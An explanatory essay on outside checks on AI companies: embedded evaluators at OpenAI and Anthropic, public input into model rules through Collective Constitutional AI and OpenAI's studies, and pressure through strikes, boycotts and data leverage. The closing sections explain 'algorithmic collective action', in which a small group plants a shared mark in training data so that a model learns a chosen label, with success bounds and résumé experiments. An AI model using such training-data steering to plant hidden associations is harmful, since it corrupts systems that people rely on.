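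OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce calls this "not comparable" to employee-level access.

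Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is glad the pilot is happening at all but concludes it doesn't meet Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls it much more restrictive than promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

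It is too early to judge the results. Anthropic announced METR's access only in mid-October, and Transluce planned to start at OpenAI in early December, so its six weeks will end in January at the earliest.

Inspectors may also have too little time and too few people. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to examine that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged this limitation themselves.)

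### Kokotajlo's compromise

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would give many more people some access to the most powerful AI systems. He used to think that openness would make the race between AI companies more dangerous. By 2025, when he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he had decided the companies would race about as hard as they could anyway. He argued that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the systems were safe, and an equally small group to decide what to do about it. Even if the systems were safe, that group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

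Under his compromise, the public would know what the latest systems can do, and could watch and criticise the people making the major decisions about them. Scientists would study the newest models and the company's safety case, its argument that it isn't endangering the public. The weights would stay closed so that terrorists couldn't get them. He wants companies to publish their best internal test results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored API access to every model in internal use. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

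Ten thousand researchers using an API would see less than METR's six, because an API reveals nothing about a company's procedures. But a company would struggle to fill ten thousand places with people friendly to it, or to keep them all quiet. The proposal therefore complements embedded evaluation well. Its drawback is that rivals and criminals would learn sooner what the newest models can do. Kokotajlo thinks companies and governments exaggerate this risk, because China's government would probably find out anyway. He also accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would have to listen to a wider range of people.

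Companies seem a long way from letting employees speak so freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, and that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

### Who lets the inspectors in?

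The main objection to this approach is that companies choose, pay or admit their own inspectors. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Goodfire had a different kind of tie to OpenAI, the company it was to assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

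Transluce isn't charging OpenAI for the pilot, and METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. But neither can do this work unless a company gives it access, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about losing that access.

A company can also withdraw its promises. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it revised its safety policy and dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a critic who counts this among his main complaints against the company. Altman's promise of employee-level access had narrowed within about two months.

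Supporters can reply that evaluators may depend on a company for access and still report honestly. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a company expelled a respected evaluator, the public would have good reason to suspect it of hiding something. This reply is reasonable while companies care about their reputations, but it is weaker in the most serious cases, because a company hiding something alarming may prefer public suspicion to an honest report.

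Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic notes that the company calls the comparison imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A legal right of entry would give AI inspectors the same protection. The European Union has partly established such a right. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly applies to models on the European market, so it may not cover those that a company is still developing or uses only internally, where Apollo thinks some of the worst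 risks arise.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A legal duty is harder to drop than a promise, but if companies can pick their own auditors, much of the objection remains. Congress could also override state rules. Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law.

Public funding would address the payment problem, though the money could still come from the industry. American banks pay for much of their own supervision through compulsory fees. Problems arise when a company can choose who receives its fees. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and moved to a different federal regulator, which was funded by the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide came close to collapse within months, and Congress later abolished that regulator. For AI, a compulsory levy would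 work best if a public body assigned the evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick lenient ones.

Even a well-paid inspector with a right of entry could report only to a government office, which would poorly protect people who mainly fear control by governments. A duty to publish the main findings would help them, with redactions limited to categories fixed in advance, much like those in METR's agreement with Anthropic. The law would also need to cover the internal models that Transluce can't write about.

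Publication still doesn't make anyone act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on a company's decisions. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider that has kept the weights can comply fully, but if it has published them, people can keep using their copies.

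## The case for collective decisions about how AI behaves

At present, the company that builds an AI system usually writes the rules that inspectors check it against. Supporters of collective decisions want the people the system affects to write those rules, or at least to have a real share in writing them. They accept that most people will never hold a model's weights and couldn't do much with them. But the law protects many citizens who couldn't draft a statute or audit a ministry, because officials have to follow it and citizens can change it.

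The servant with a kind master can escape his power in two ways. She can leave, which is roughly what a copy of the weights offers, or she and others can hold him to rules that he can't change on his own. The second way matters most to people who can't leave, like the woman on a disability benefit, who can't take her claim to a rival agency. Suppose a panel chosen by lot decided that the agency may not count gaps in a work history and must keep paying until an official has reviewed the flag. If the agency had to obey, she would be much safer, and nobody on the panel would need to look inside the model.

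Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think the moral case for letting the public make a decision is stronger when the decision harms or benefits outsiders, when those outsiders can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The benefits model meets all three conditions, but the tone of someone's personal chatbot meets none, and Ovadya and colleagues would leave most choices of that kind to the user.

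### From a thousand Americans to a trained model

The best-documented attempt to decide collectively how an AI behaves is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe it in detail from start to finish in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The models are long out of date, but anyone who tried this today would have to go through the same steps.

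The project used Anthropic's method of training a model on a "constitution", a list of written principles. Many developers have instead relied on paid workers who compare answers and pick the better one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than those workers' choices. Written principles also make public input practical, since anyone can write one in ordinary English.

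The team first had a survey company recruit 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools didn't let the team balance the sample by race. The team also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since an unscreened pilot had produced poor data. Screening made the answers more usable, but it excluded people who might be affected by an AI system without ever having heard of the technology.

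The participants got a short briefing with instructions, a page of frequently asked questions and 21 example statements. They heard no expert witnesses and had no discussion, so the exercise was less like a mini-public than a survey in which the respondents write many of the questions.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed statements that were repetitive, hateful, unintelligible or off the subject, which left 275.

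### How Polis finds agreement

Polis could simply rank statements by their share of "agree" votes. But then a large bloc could fill the constitution with principles that a smaller bloc detests. So the software first sorts people into what the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other. It does this from their votes alone, without knowing their party, age or religion. It then estimates, for each group, the chance that a random member would agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together:

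score = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) in group 1 × (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) in group 2, and so on for any further groups.

The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, says the added numbers handle sparse votes. With them, a group that hasn't voted on a statement gets an estimate of one half, and the software never divides by zero.

Suppose two groups of 100 people all vote on two statements. If 55 people in each group back the first statement, it scores 56/102 × 56/102, or about 0.30. If 90 people in one group and 20 in the other back the second, it scores 91/102 × 21/102, or about 0.18. Both statements have the support of 110 people out of 200, but Polis ranks the first higher because it multiplies the groups' figures, so low support in any group pulls the score down. The score also depends on the number of groups. With three groups at 55%, the first statement would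 score only about 0.17, even though it would be just as popular.

Huang and colleagues found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which required about 85% agreement in both groups, or near-unanimity in one and at least 72% in the other. Somewhat fewer than half of the 275 statements qualified. The team chose this cut-off only to make a fair comparison with Anthropic's existing constitution. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 ideas too.

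The American participants agreed with each other more than one might expect. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. This is encouraging, but many of the statements were ones that few people oppose, such as "AI should be respectful," and people who agree on that may still disagree about whether a joke about the Pope is respectful.

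### Rules, training and results

The researchers turned the statements into rules by merging those that overlapped and rewording each as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Three people did the merging independently and then settled their differences. This limits any one person's influence, but the researchers still decide the final text.

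Huang and colleagues didn't ask the public what to do when two principles conflict. They left that to the model, and they admit that such trade-offs will need much more human input. This is a serious gap, because the hard cases are usually those where helpfulness conflicts with caution, or free speech with respect. Leaving these conflicts to the model gives it a lot of power, just as a legislature that passed 95 laws without any order of priority would give a lot of power to its judges.

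In the training method, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a given principle. The developer then trains the model to write answers the judge would prefer. The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, so any difference between the models should have come from the principles.

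About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often asked for good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The two models did about equally well in tests of language understanding and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test for social stereotypes. Human raters found the models about equally helpful and slightly preferred Anthropic's on harmlessness, though the difference was only just statistically significant. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while Anthropic's declined to answer.

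So the public's principles didn't ruin the model, and they seem to have changed it in the direction people wanted. But Huang and colleagues never measured how well the model followed the principles. In February 2025, *C3AI* (2025) still described how far such a model follows a particular principle as uninvestigated. People who write rules for a model also need to know whether it follows them, which is a separate problem when they can't inspect it.

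The public's model remained a research project, but according to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it deployed. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 3 models describes a principle from the project that encourages respect for disability rights. This changed a widely used product, but Anthropic chose the clause and could have used none.

### OpenAI's thousand

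In 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. By February, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, gives the results of a study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

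Participants, who didn't read the Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

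The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later work does, random guessing would score 50%. The model that ranked the answers was also trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that had little to do with the Spec.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, some with a reasoning model and some through a researcher who read people's explanations. It didn't ask the participants whether the drafts reflected what they meant. OpenAI then reviewed the drafts internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting some.

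LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, reports the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. OpenAI postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) still told models not to write erotica, but noted that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first version in May 2024.

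OpenAI may well have been right about tailored political content. A participant who looks at one persuasive letter finds it harmless and has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a different letter to each of ten million voters. OpenAI pointed out that people judged each case without weighing such effects. But this is as much a reason to give the public more information and time as it is to let the company decide. A panel that had spent a weekend with election officials and campaign staff might have come to the same conclusion, and the refusal would then have been the panel's decision rather than OpenAI's. The case also shows that public input doesn't always make AI more cautious, since here the public asked for looser rules than the company would accept.

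It is unclear how much the adopted change affected any model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do, and says that training can lag behind it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. People outside the company can complain, publish criticism or take part in a study, but they don't have a vote.

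### Recording why people disagree

In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), further work on the same study that aimed to record why people preferred one answer to another. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write their own. The cleaned data contain 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

The researchers released the data in two forms. The full version keeps the disagreements. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the answer to include the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and for this prompt none of them covers whether to discuss religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views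 among the participants. It favours the criteria with the highest average ratings, and an average, unlike the Polis score, doesn't protect a dissenting group.

They then asked 982 people, most of whom had taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking fairly well, putting about 75% of the pairs in the right order. This suggests that a list of public criteria can reflect what a crowd likes, but that it will be hard to write one set of rules that suits everybody.

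CoVal lets outsiders measure the gap between what a model does and what a group of people wanted, though it didn't change a model's rules. OpenAI published the data for others to use.

### How much power changed hands?

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to compare such efforts. Their Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5, according to how much of a decision the company or government has handed over to a democratic process. Applied to the benefits agency, the levels would look like this:

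| Level | What happens to the rules for flagging claims |
|---|---|
| L0 | The agency writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | The agency asks a public panel for advice when it wants to, and uses what it likes. |
| L2 | The panel writes finished rules, which take effect unless the agency amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | The panel's rules bind the agency, as long as it is feasible to carry them out. |
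| L4 | A set event, such as the purchase of a new model, automatically convenes a panel with binding power. |
| L5 | Public bodies that check one another also decide when panels meet and how they work. |

They put Collective Constitutional AI "arguably" at L1, and they also put Meta's Community Forums there, which gathered the views of representative groups on AI. OpenAI's 2025 study seems to belong at L1 too, since the company chose when to ask and what to accept. CoVal is hard to place even at L1, because it informs debate but isn't tied to a decision.

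Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, reaches L4 for those posts because its rulings are regular and binding. Its advice on Meta's general policies isn't binding and gets L1. The board is the only body among these examples with binding power, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public, and the representative bodies have only advised.

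Moving up one level needn't be hard. Ovadya and colleagues think Collective Constitutional AI could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results. Anthropic would still have had a veto, but outsiders could have recognised when it was used.

A higher level isn't always better, because a company could bind itself to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether the participants were representative and well informed, whether they had time to deliberate, and whether somebody could have manipulated the result. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's process did very well on information and deliberation. It would have been rash to let a short online exercise dictate the behaviour of a model that millions of people use, but companies that never pay for a better process can keep using this excuse indefinitely.

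### Advice a company can ignore

Critics call this consultation without power. They say a company can ask a thousand people what they want, take the suggestions that suit it, and then advertise that the public helped write its rules. At L1 the criticism is fair, because even a well-meaning company keeps all the power, and the public is protected only as long as the company chooses to listen.

Something similar happened in France to a much more serious exercise, a convention of 150 citizens chosen by lot who spent months in 2019 and 2020 drawing up measures to cut carbon emissions. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their 149 proposals on "without filter". He rejected three outright, and his government weakened many of the others. The members protested, but the convention had finished its work and had no way to make him keep his word.

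Some political scientists think this weakness is built into mini-publics. People in politics usually act as members of parties, unions, churches or movements, which last for decades and can punish a government that cheats them. They bargain with their opponents because they know they'll meet them again. A panel of strangers who put their interests aside for a few weekends has no such leverage. By contrast, doctors, patients and donor families who wanted different things argued for about ten years over the American formula for allocating donated kidneys, and most of them could live with the eventual compromise.

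Supporters can point to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum the following year, and two thirds of voters chose repeal. The assembly had no power itself, but it was part of a process that ended in a binding vote. Assemblies like this seem to work best when an institution with power is waiting for the result, and when organised groups will put pressure on that institution if it ignores them. An AI company faces neither by default. Outside groups could apply pressure through strikes, boycotts or publicity, and a law could provide the institution.

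Ovadya and colleagues hope companies will also see an advantage in giving up some power. A democratic process might settle arguments that paralyse a company's own staff, and would harm the company less than an antitrust case or the loss of public trust. This is plausible for a few controversial questions. But a company can often get much of the same goodwill from advice it is free to ignore, so it has little reason to go beyond L1 unless outsiders learn to distinguish such advice from giving up power, which the levels could help them do.

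### Himmelreich's objections

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against public participation in decisions about AI in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He thinks many of these decisions don't need the kind of legitimacy that participation provides, and that participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. He adds that it takes a lot of time and money, which leads to further injustices, and that a public focused on some moral problems will overlook others. He would rather make existing government agencies and officials more democratic.

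His point about legitimacy is strong for most of what chatbots do, such as formatting a recipe, which doesn't require a citizens' assembly. It is weaker when a model helps decide who gets a government benefit, because the state is then using its power over people and owes them a say in the rules. A company also has a kind of public power, even if no law gave it any, when its defaults shape how hundreds of millions of people hear about politics.

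Meetings that anyone may attend draw mostly people who can spare the time and money to take part. Organisers can reduce this problem by choosing members by lot, paying them and covering childcare. Asking a thousand people questions online also costs an AI company very little compared with training a model. But a good process would cost more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and nobody could run one for every decision.

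Ovadya and colleagues respond to the worry about duplication by saying that governments should regulate but can't do everything. Companies make decisions faster than legislatures, know more about their own systems and operate across borders. Some governments are also less democratic than a decent panel would be. These points are true, but Himmelreich's alternative fits the benefits case rather well. The agency is already a public body, with ministers above it and courts to review its decisions. If a legislature required it to consult claimants and publish its rules for flagging, that might protect the woman more reliably than a panel at the company that made the model. The two approaches are compatible, and Ovadya and colleagues mean their levels to apply to regulators as well as companies.

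### Majorities and small minorities

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. A bare majority couldn't get a statement adopted, though, because the Polis score required broad support in both opinion groups. But the score protects only people who vote differently from others on enough statements to form a group.

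Suppose 1,000 people take part, 20 of them use wheelchairs, and Polis sorts the participants into two groups of 500 with ten wheelchair users in each. If all 20 oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 491/502 × 491/502, or about 0.96. That equals the highest score of any statement in the Anthropic project. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that the rule would affect the people who objected to it.

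In fact the American participants treated disabled people rather well, and wanted a principle on accessibility that Anthropic's constitution lacked. But a minority isn't secure if it depends on the majority's goodwill. Democracies usually protect minorities with rights that an ordinary vote can't remove, and courts to enforce them. A process for setting an AI's rules could do the same by excluding some rules from the start, as Anthropic did in a way when it drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It could also give extra seats to the people a system affects most, or require the support of a separate panel of them. But somebody would have to decide who is most affected, which can be as contentious as the rule itself.

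### Who sets the questions?

The company's influence begins before anyone votes. OpenAI selected the prompts and produced the answers that its participants ranked. Anthropic's participants had more freedom because they could write their own statements, but those statements had to be about how a chatbot should behave. The team removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution couldn't give the model the means to do it. That was reasonable on technical grounds, but it also meant that the process couldn't consider suggestions about what the company should build.

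The questions put to a panel have to be narrowed somewhat, because a panel that can discuss anything will probably not produce a usable rule. In the pilots for Anthropic's project, participants without examples were often confused about what to propose. But it is a problem if the company always does the narrowing, because it will tend to ask about tone, politeness and balance, where it can accept almost any answer. It is less likely to ask whether to release a model at all, whether to sell it to a police force, or how much of the profit to share.

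An independent organiser could draft the questions, and Ovadya and colleagues expect such organisers to run many of the processes. Participants could also have the right to add questions and to call the company's staff to answer them. At L4, the panel would meet whenever certain events, fixed in advance, occurred, so the company couldn't avoid an awkward subject by not asking about it. At L5, the public bodies would also control the agenda. Until then, a panel may be given only minor questions, such as how polite the benefits agency's letters should be, while the agency still decides alone whose payments to stop.

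## The case for organised pressure on AI companies

A company can give a public panel trivial questions, or ignore its answers, because it loses nothing if the panel is unhappy. Supporters of organised pressure want it to have something to lose. AI companies need customers to pay them, staff to build the models, data to train them on, and permission from governments to build data centres and sell their products. The people who supply these things can refuse to cooperate or set conditions. Like the people who boycotted the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, they can do this without understanding how the technology works.

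### The writers' strike

In May 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike. The dispute was mostly about pay and staffing, but the writers also wanted the studios to agree not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, and not to train AI on the guild's scripts. The studios rejected this and instead offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

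The writers were on strike for 148 days. Under the contract they won, a studio can't reduce a writer's credit or fee by giving her an AI-generated draft to polish. It must tell her if material it gives her came from AI, and it can't require her to use AI. The guild didn't get the ban on AI training it wanted, and only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts is unlawful.

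A studio can't ignore this contract as it could ignore advice, because the guild can take it to arbitration. But the contract ran only until May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over the same protections again. It also bound only the studios that use AI, not the companies that make it. Binding the organisations that use AI would be enough for many people, such as the woman whose benefits claim was flagged, who has more to fear from the agency than from the company that made its model.

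The claimant can't put pressure on the agency by striking, because the agency would save money if she stopped claiming. The writers had a union, a legal right to stop work, and skills that the studios couldn't easily get elsewhere.

### Leaving ChatGPT

Customers can at least stop paying for AI products. In late January 2026, a few dozen young, left-leaning Americans started QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists two of their complaints. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump, and that the US immigration enforcement agency was screening résumés with a tool built on one of OpenAI's models. The organisers reported 17,000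 sign-ups by mid-February. The campaign's website claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, which Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* describes as unverified.

The boycott grew after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. Anthropic had just refused similar terms because it wanted guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* (Singh, 2026) reports data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on 28 February at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%.

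In early March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part in its boycott. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that this figure included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott on social media. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so it would have lost less than 0.3% of them even if all 2.5 million had been users and had left for good.

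OpenAI made some concessions. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and said the company was working with the Pentagon to clarify it. He wanted the terms to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, and said they would stop intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services. But the deal stayed in place, and the changes didn't address the complaints that had started the boycott. Users couldn't enforce the changes either, because the contract was between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

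It's hard to find a lasting effect of the boycott on OpenAI's business. By June, Sensor Tower counted a billion monthly users of the ChatGPT app, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Hale (2026) reported the same month, in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, that customers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. The boycott may have contributed, but people also switch when a rival improves. Similarweb, another research firm, had already warned that politics might not fully explain Claude's rise, according to Qazinform's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal*. The new terms came amid the backlash, but the timing doesn't prove that the boycott produced them.

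Governments can use the same kind of pressure. KTVU reports that the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after their dispute. The state is a much larger customer than any individual, which should worry people who mainly fear government control.

### Employees

AI companies may find their researchers harder to replace than their customers. In July 2026, employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter doesn't withhold any work, so its force depends largely on whether managers think the signatories might leave. About two months later, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced them.

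In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise. The employees had won a concession, but they had no contract that would let them enforce it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that investors also pressed for his return and that the board hadn't given clear and persuasive reasons for dismissing him. Still, the episode showed that employees can have a lot of power. They used it to overrule a non-profit board whose job was to protect the company's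 public mission, so employees' interests may differ from everyone else's.

### Bargaining with data

People who don't work for an AI company or pay it may still supply its data. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and his co-authors call the power this gives them "data leverage". In a data strike, people stop contributing, for example by leaving a website or refusing permission to train on their conversations. People can also give their data to a competitor they prefer.

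Giving data to a competitor may work better than withholding it from a large company, because models usually gain less from each additional record as their data grows. Suppose a tenth of the nurses on a medical forum withdraw their posts from a large AI company. The company still has the other nurses' posts, and its model may hardly get worse. If the same nurses gave their posts to a small competitor with no medical data, its model could improve a lot.

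Either threat can help a group bargain for payment or for limits on how a company uses its data, but the group needs someone to negotiate for it. Cohen and Suzor discuss proposed laws that would let data cooperatives negotiate terms with AI developers. They compare these proposals to the Australian and Canadian laws on bargaining between digital platforms and news publishers, which they call a flawed precedent. One danger is that a company can avoid bargaining by dropping the content. Meta responded to Canada's law in August 2023 by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there, since it could do without the articles more easily than many publishers could do without its readers.

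### How a small group can steer a system

People can also keep contributing data but agree on what they contribute. This is called algorithmic collective action, which Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues formalised mathematically in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). One person has almost no effect on a system trained on millions of records, but a group acting the same way creates a pattern for the system to learn.

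Drivers for DoorDash, an American delivery app, tried something similar with the #DeclineNow campaign, which urged them to turn down badly paid orders so that the app's algorithm would raise the offers. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical models, including one that the campaign later inspired.

Hardt and colleagues study systems that sort things into categories, such as a website that labels freelancers by skill. A group wants the system to connect a shared mark, perhaps a harmless detail of formatting, with a particular label. If members can set both the mark and the label on their own records, their success is at least:

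S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × (((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)) × ξ

The symbols mean:

- α is the group's share of the people whose data train the system.
- S(α) is the chance that the system gives the desired label to a randomly chosen record once someone adds the mark to it.
- ξ is an upper limit on how often the mark appears in ordinary data.
- Δ is the largest gap, among records with the mark, between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the desired label in ordinary data. It can't exceed 1.
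- ε measures how far the system falls short of the best predictions its training data allow. It is 0 for a perfect learner, and the formula requires it to be below 0.5.

Suppose 100,000 people use a website and 500 of them form a group, so α is 0.005. The mark appears in at most one ordinary record in 2,000, so ξ is 0.0005. If Δ is 1, which is the hardest case, and the learner is perfect, so ε is 0, then the middle fraction is 1 and the calculation is 1 − (0.995 / 0.005) × 0.0005, or about 0.90. Half a per cent of the users are therefore guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time.

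They can do this because, among the records that carry the mark, theirs outnumber everyone else's by about ten to one, so the system learns what the mark means mostly from them. If one ordinary record in 200 had the mark, the guarantee would fall to almost nothing. The group might still succeed, since the formula gives only a minimum, but it couldn't count on doing so.

In the experiment, Hardt and colleagues trained a small language model more than 2,000 times on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform to predict which of ten skills each freelancer had. When the simulated group controlled both the text and the labels, it succeeded consistently with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or under 0.5%. When it could change only the text, it needed about a tenth of the résumés that already had the desired label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even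 then, it could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top one.

Most people are in this weaker position, because the company or agency usually decides the labels. Claimants can describe their circumstances but can't record their own claims as approved.

Hardt and colleagues also consider a group that wants a system to ignore something, such as gaps in people's work histories. This usually takes more people, because the group has to counteract what the system learns about those gaps from ordinary data. If knowing about a gap changes the probability of any label by one percentage point on average, the group would need about 17% of the population to guarantee 90% success, even against a perfect learner. These results are therefore more encouraging for people who want to promote something unusual than for people who want a system to stop treating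 them unfairly.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who put a little-known artist's song at carefully chosen positions in their own playlists. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that groups with under 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times more recommendations. Other songs kept most of their recommendations, and the fans' own recommendations remained as good as before. This tactic is much easier to defend than falsely labelling yourself a software developer, because the fans would be listing songs they wanted others to hear.

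### Rival groups and firms that adapt

These calculations assume one organised group and a firm that doesn't respond. Battiloro and colleagues model several groups, where a rival reduces a group's guarantee if it uses a similar mark and wants a different label. For example, if the rival has 2% of the users and a tenth of its records happen to carry the first group's mark, the first group's guarantee falls from about 90% to about 50%. This penalty disappears if both groups want the same label.

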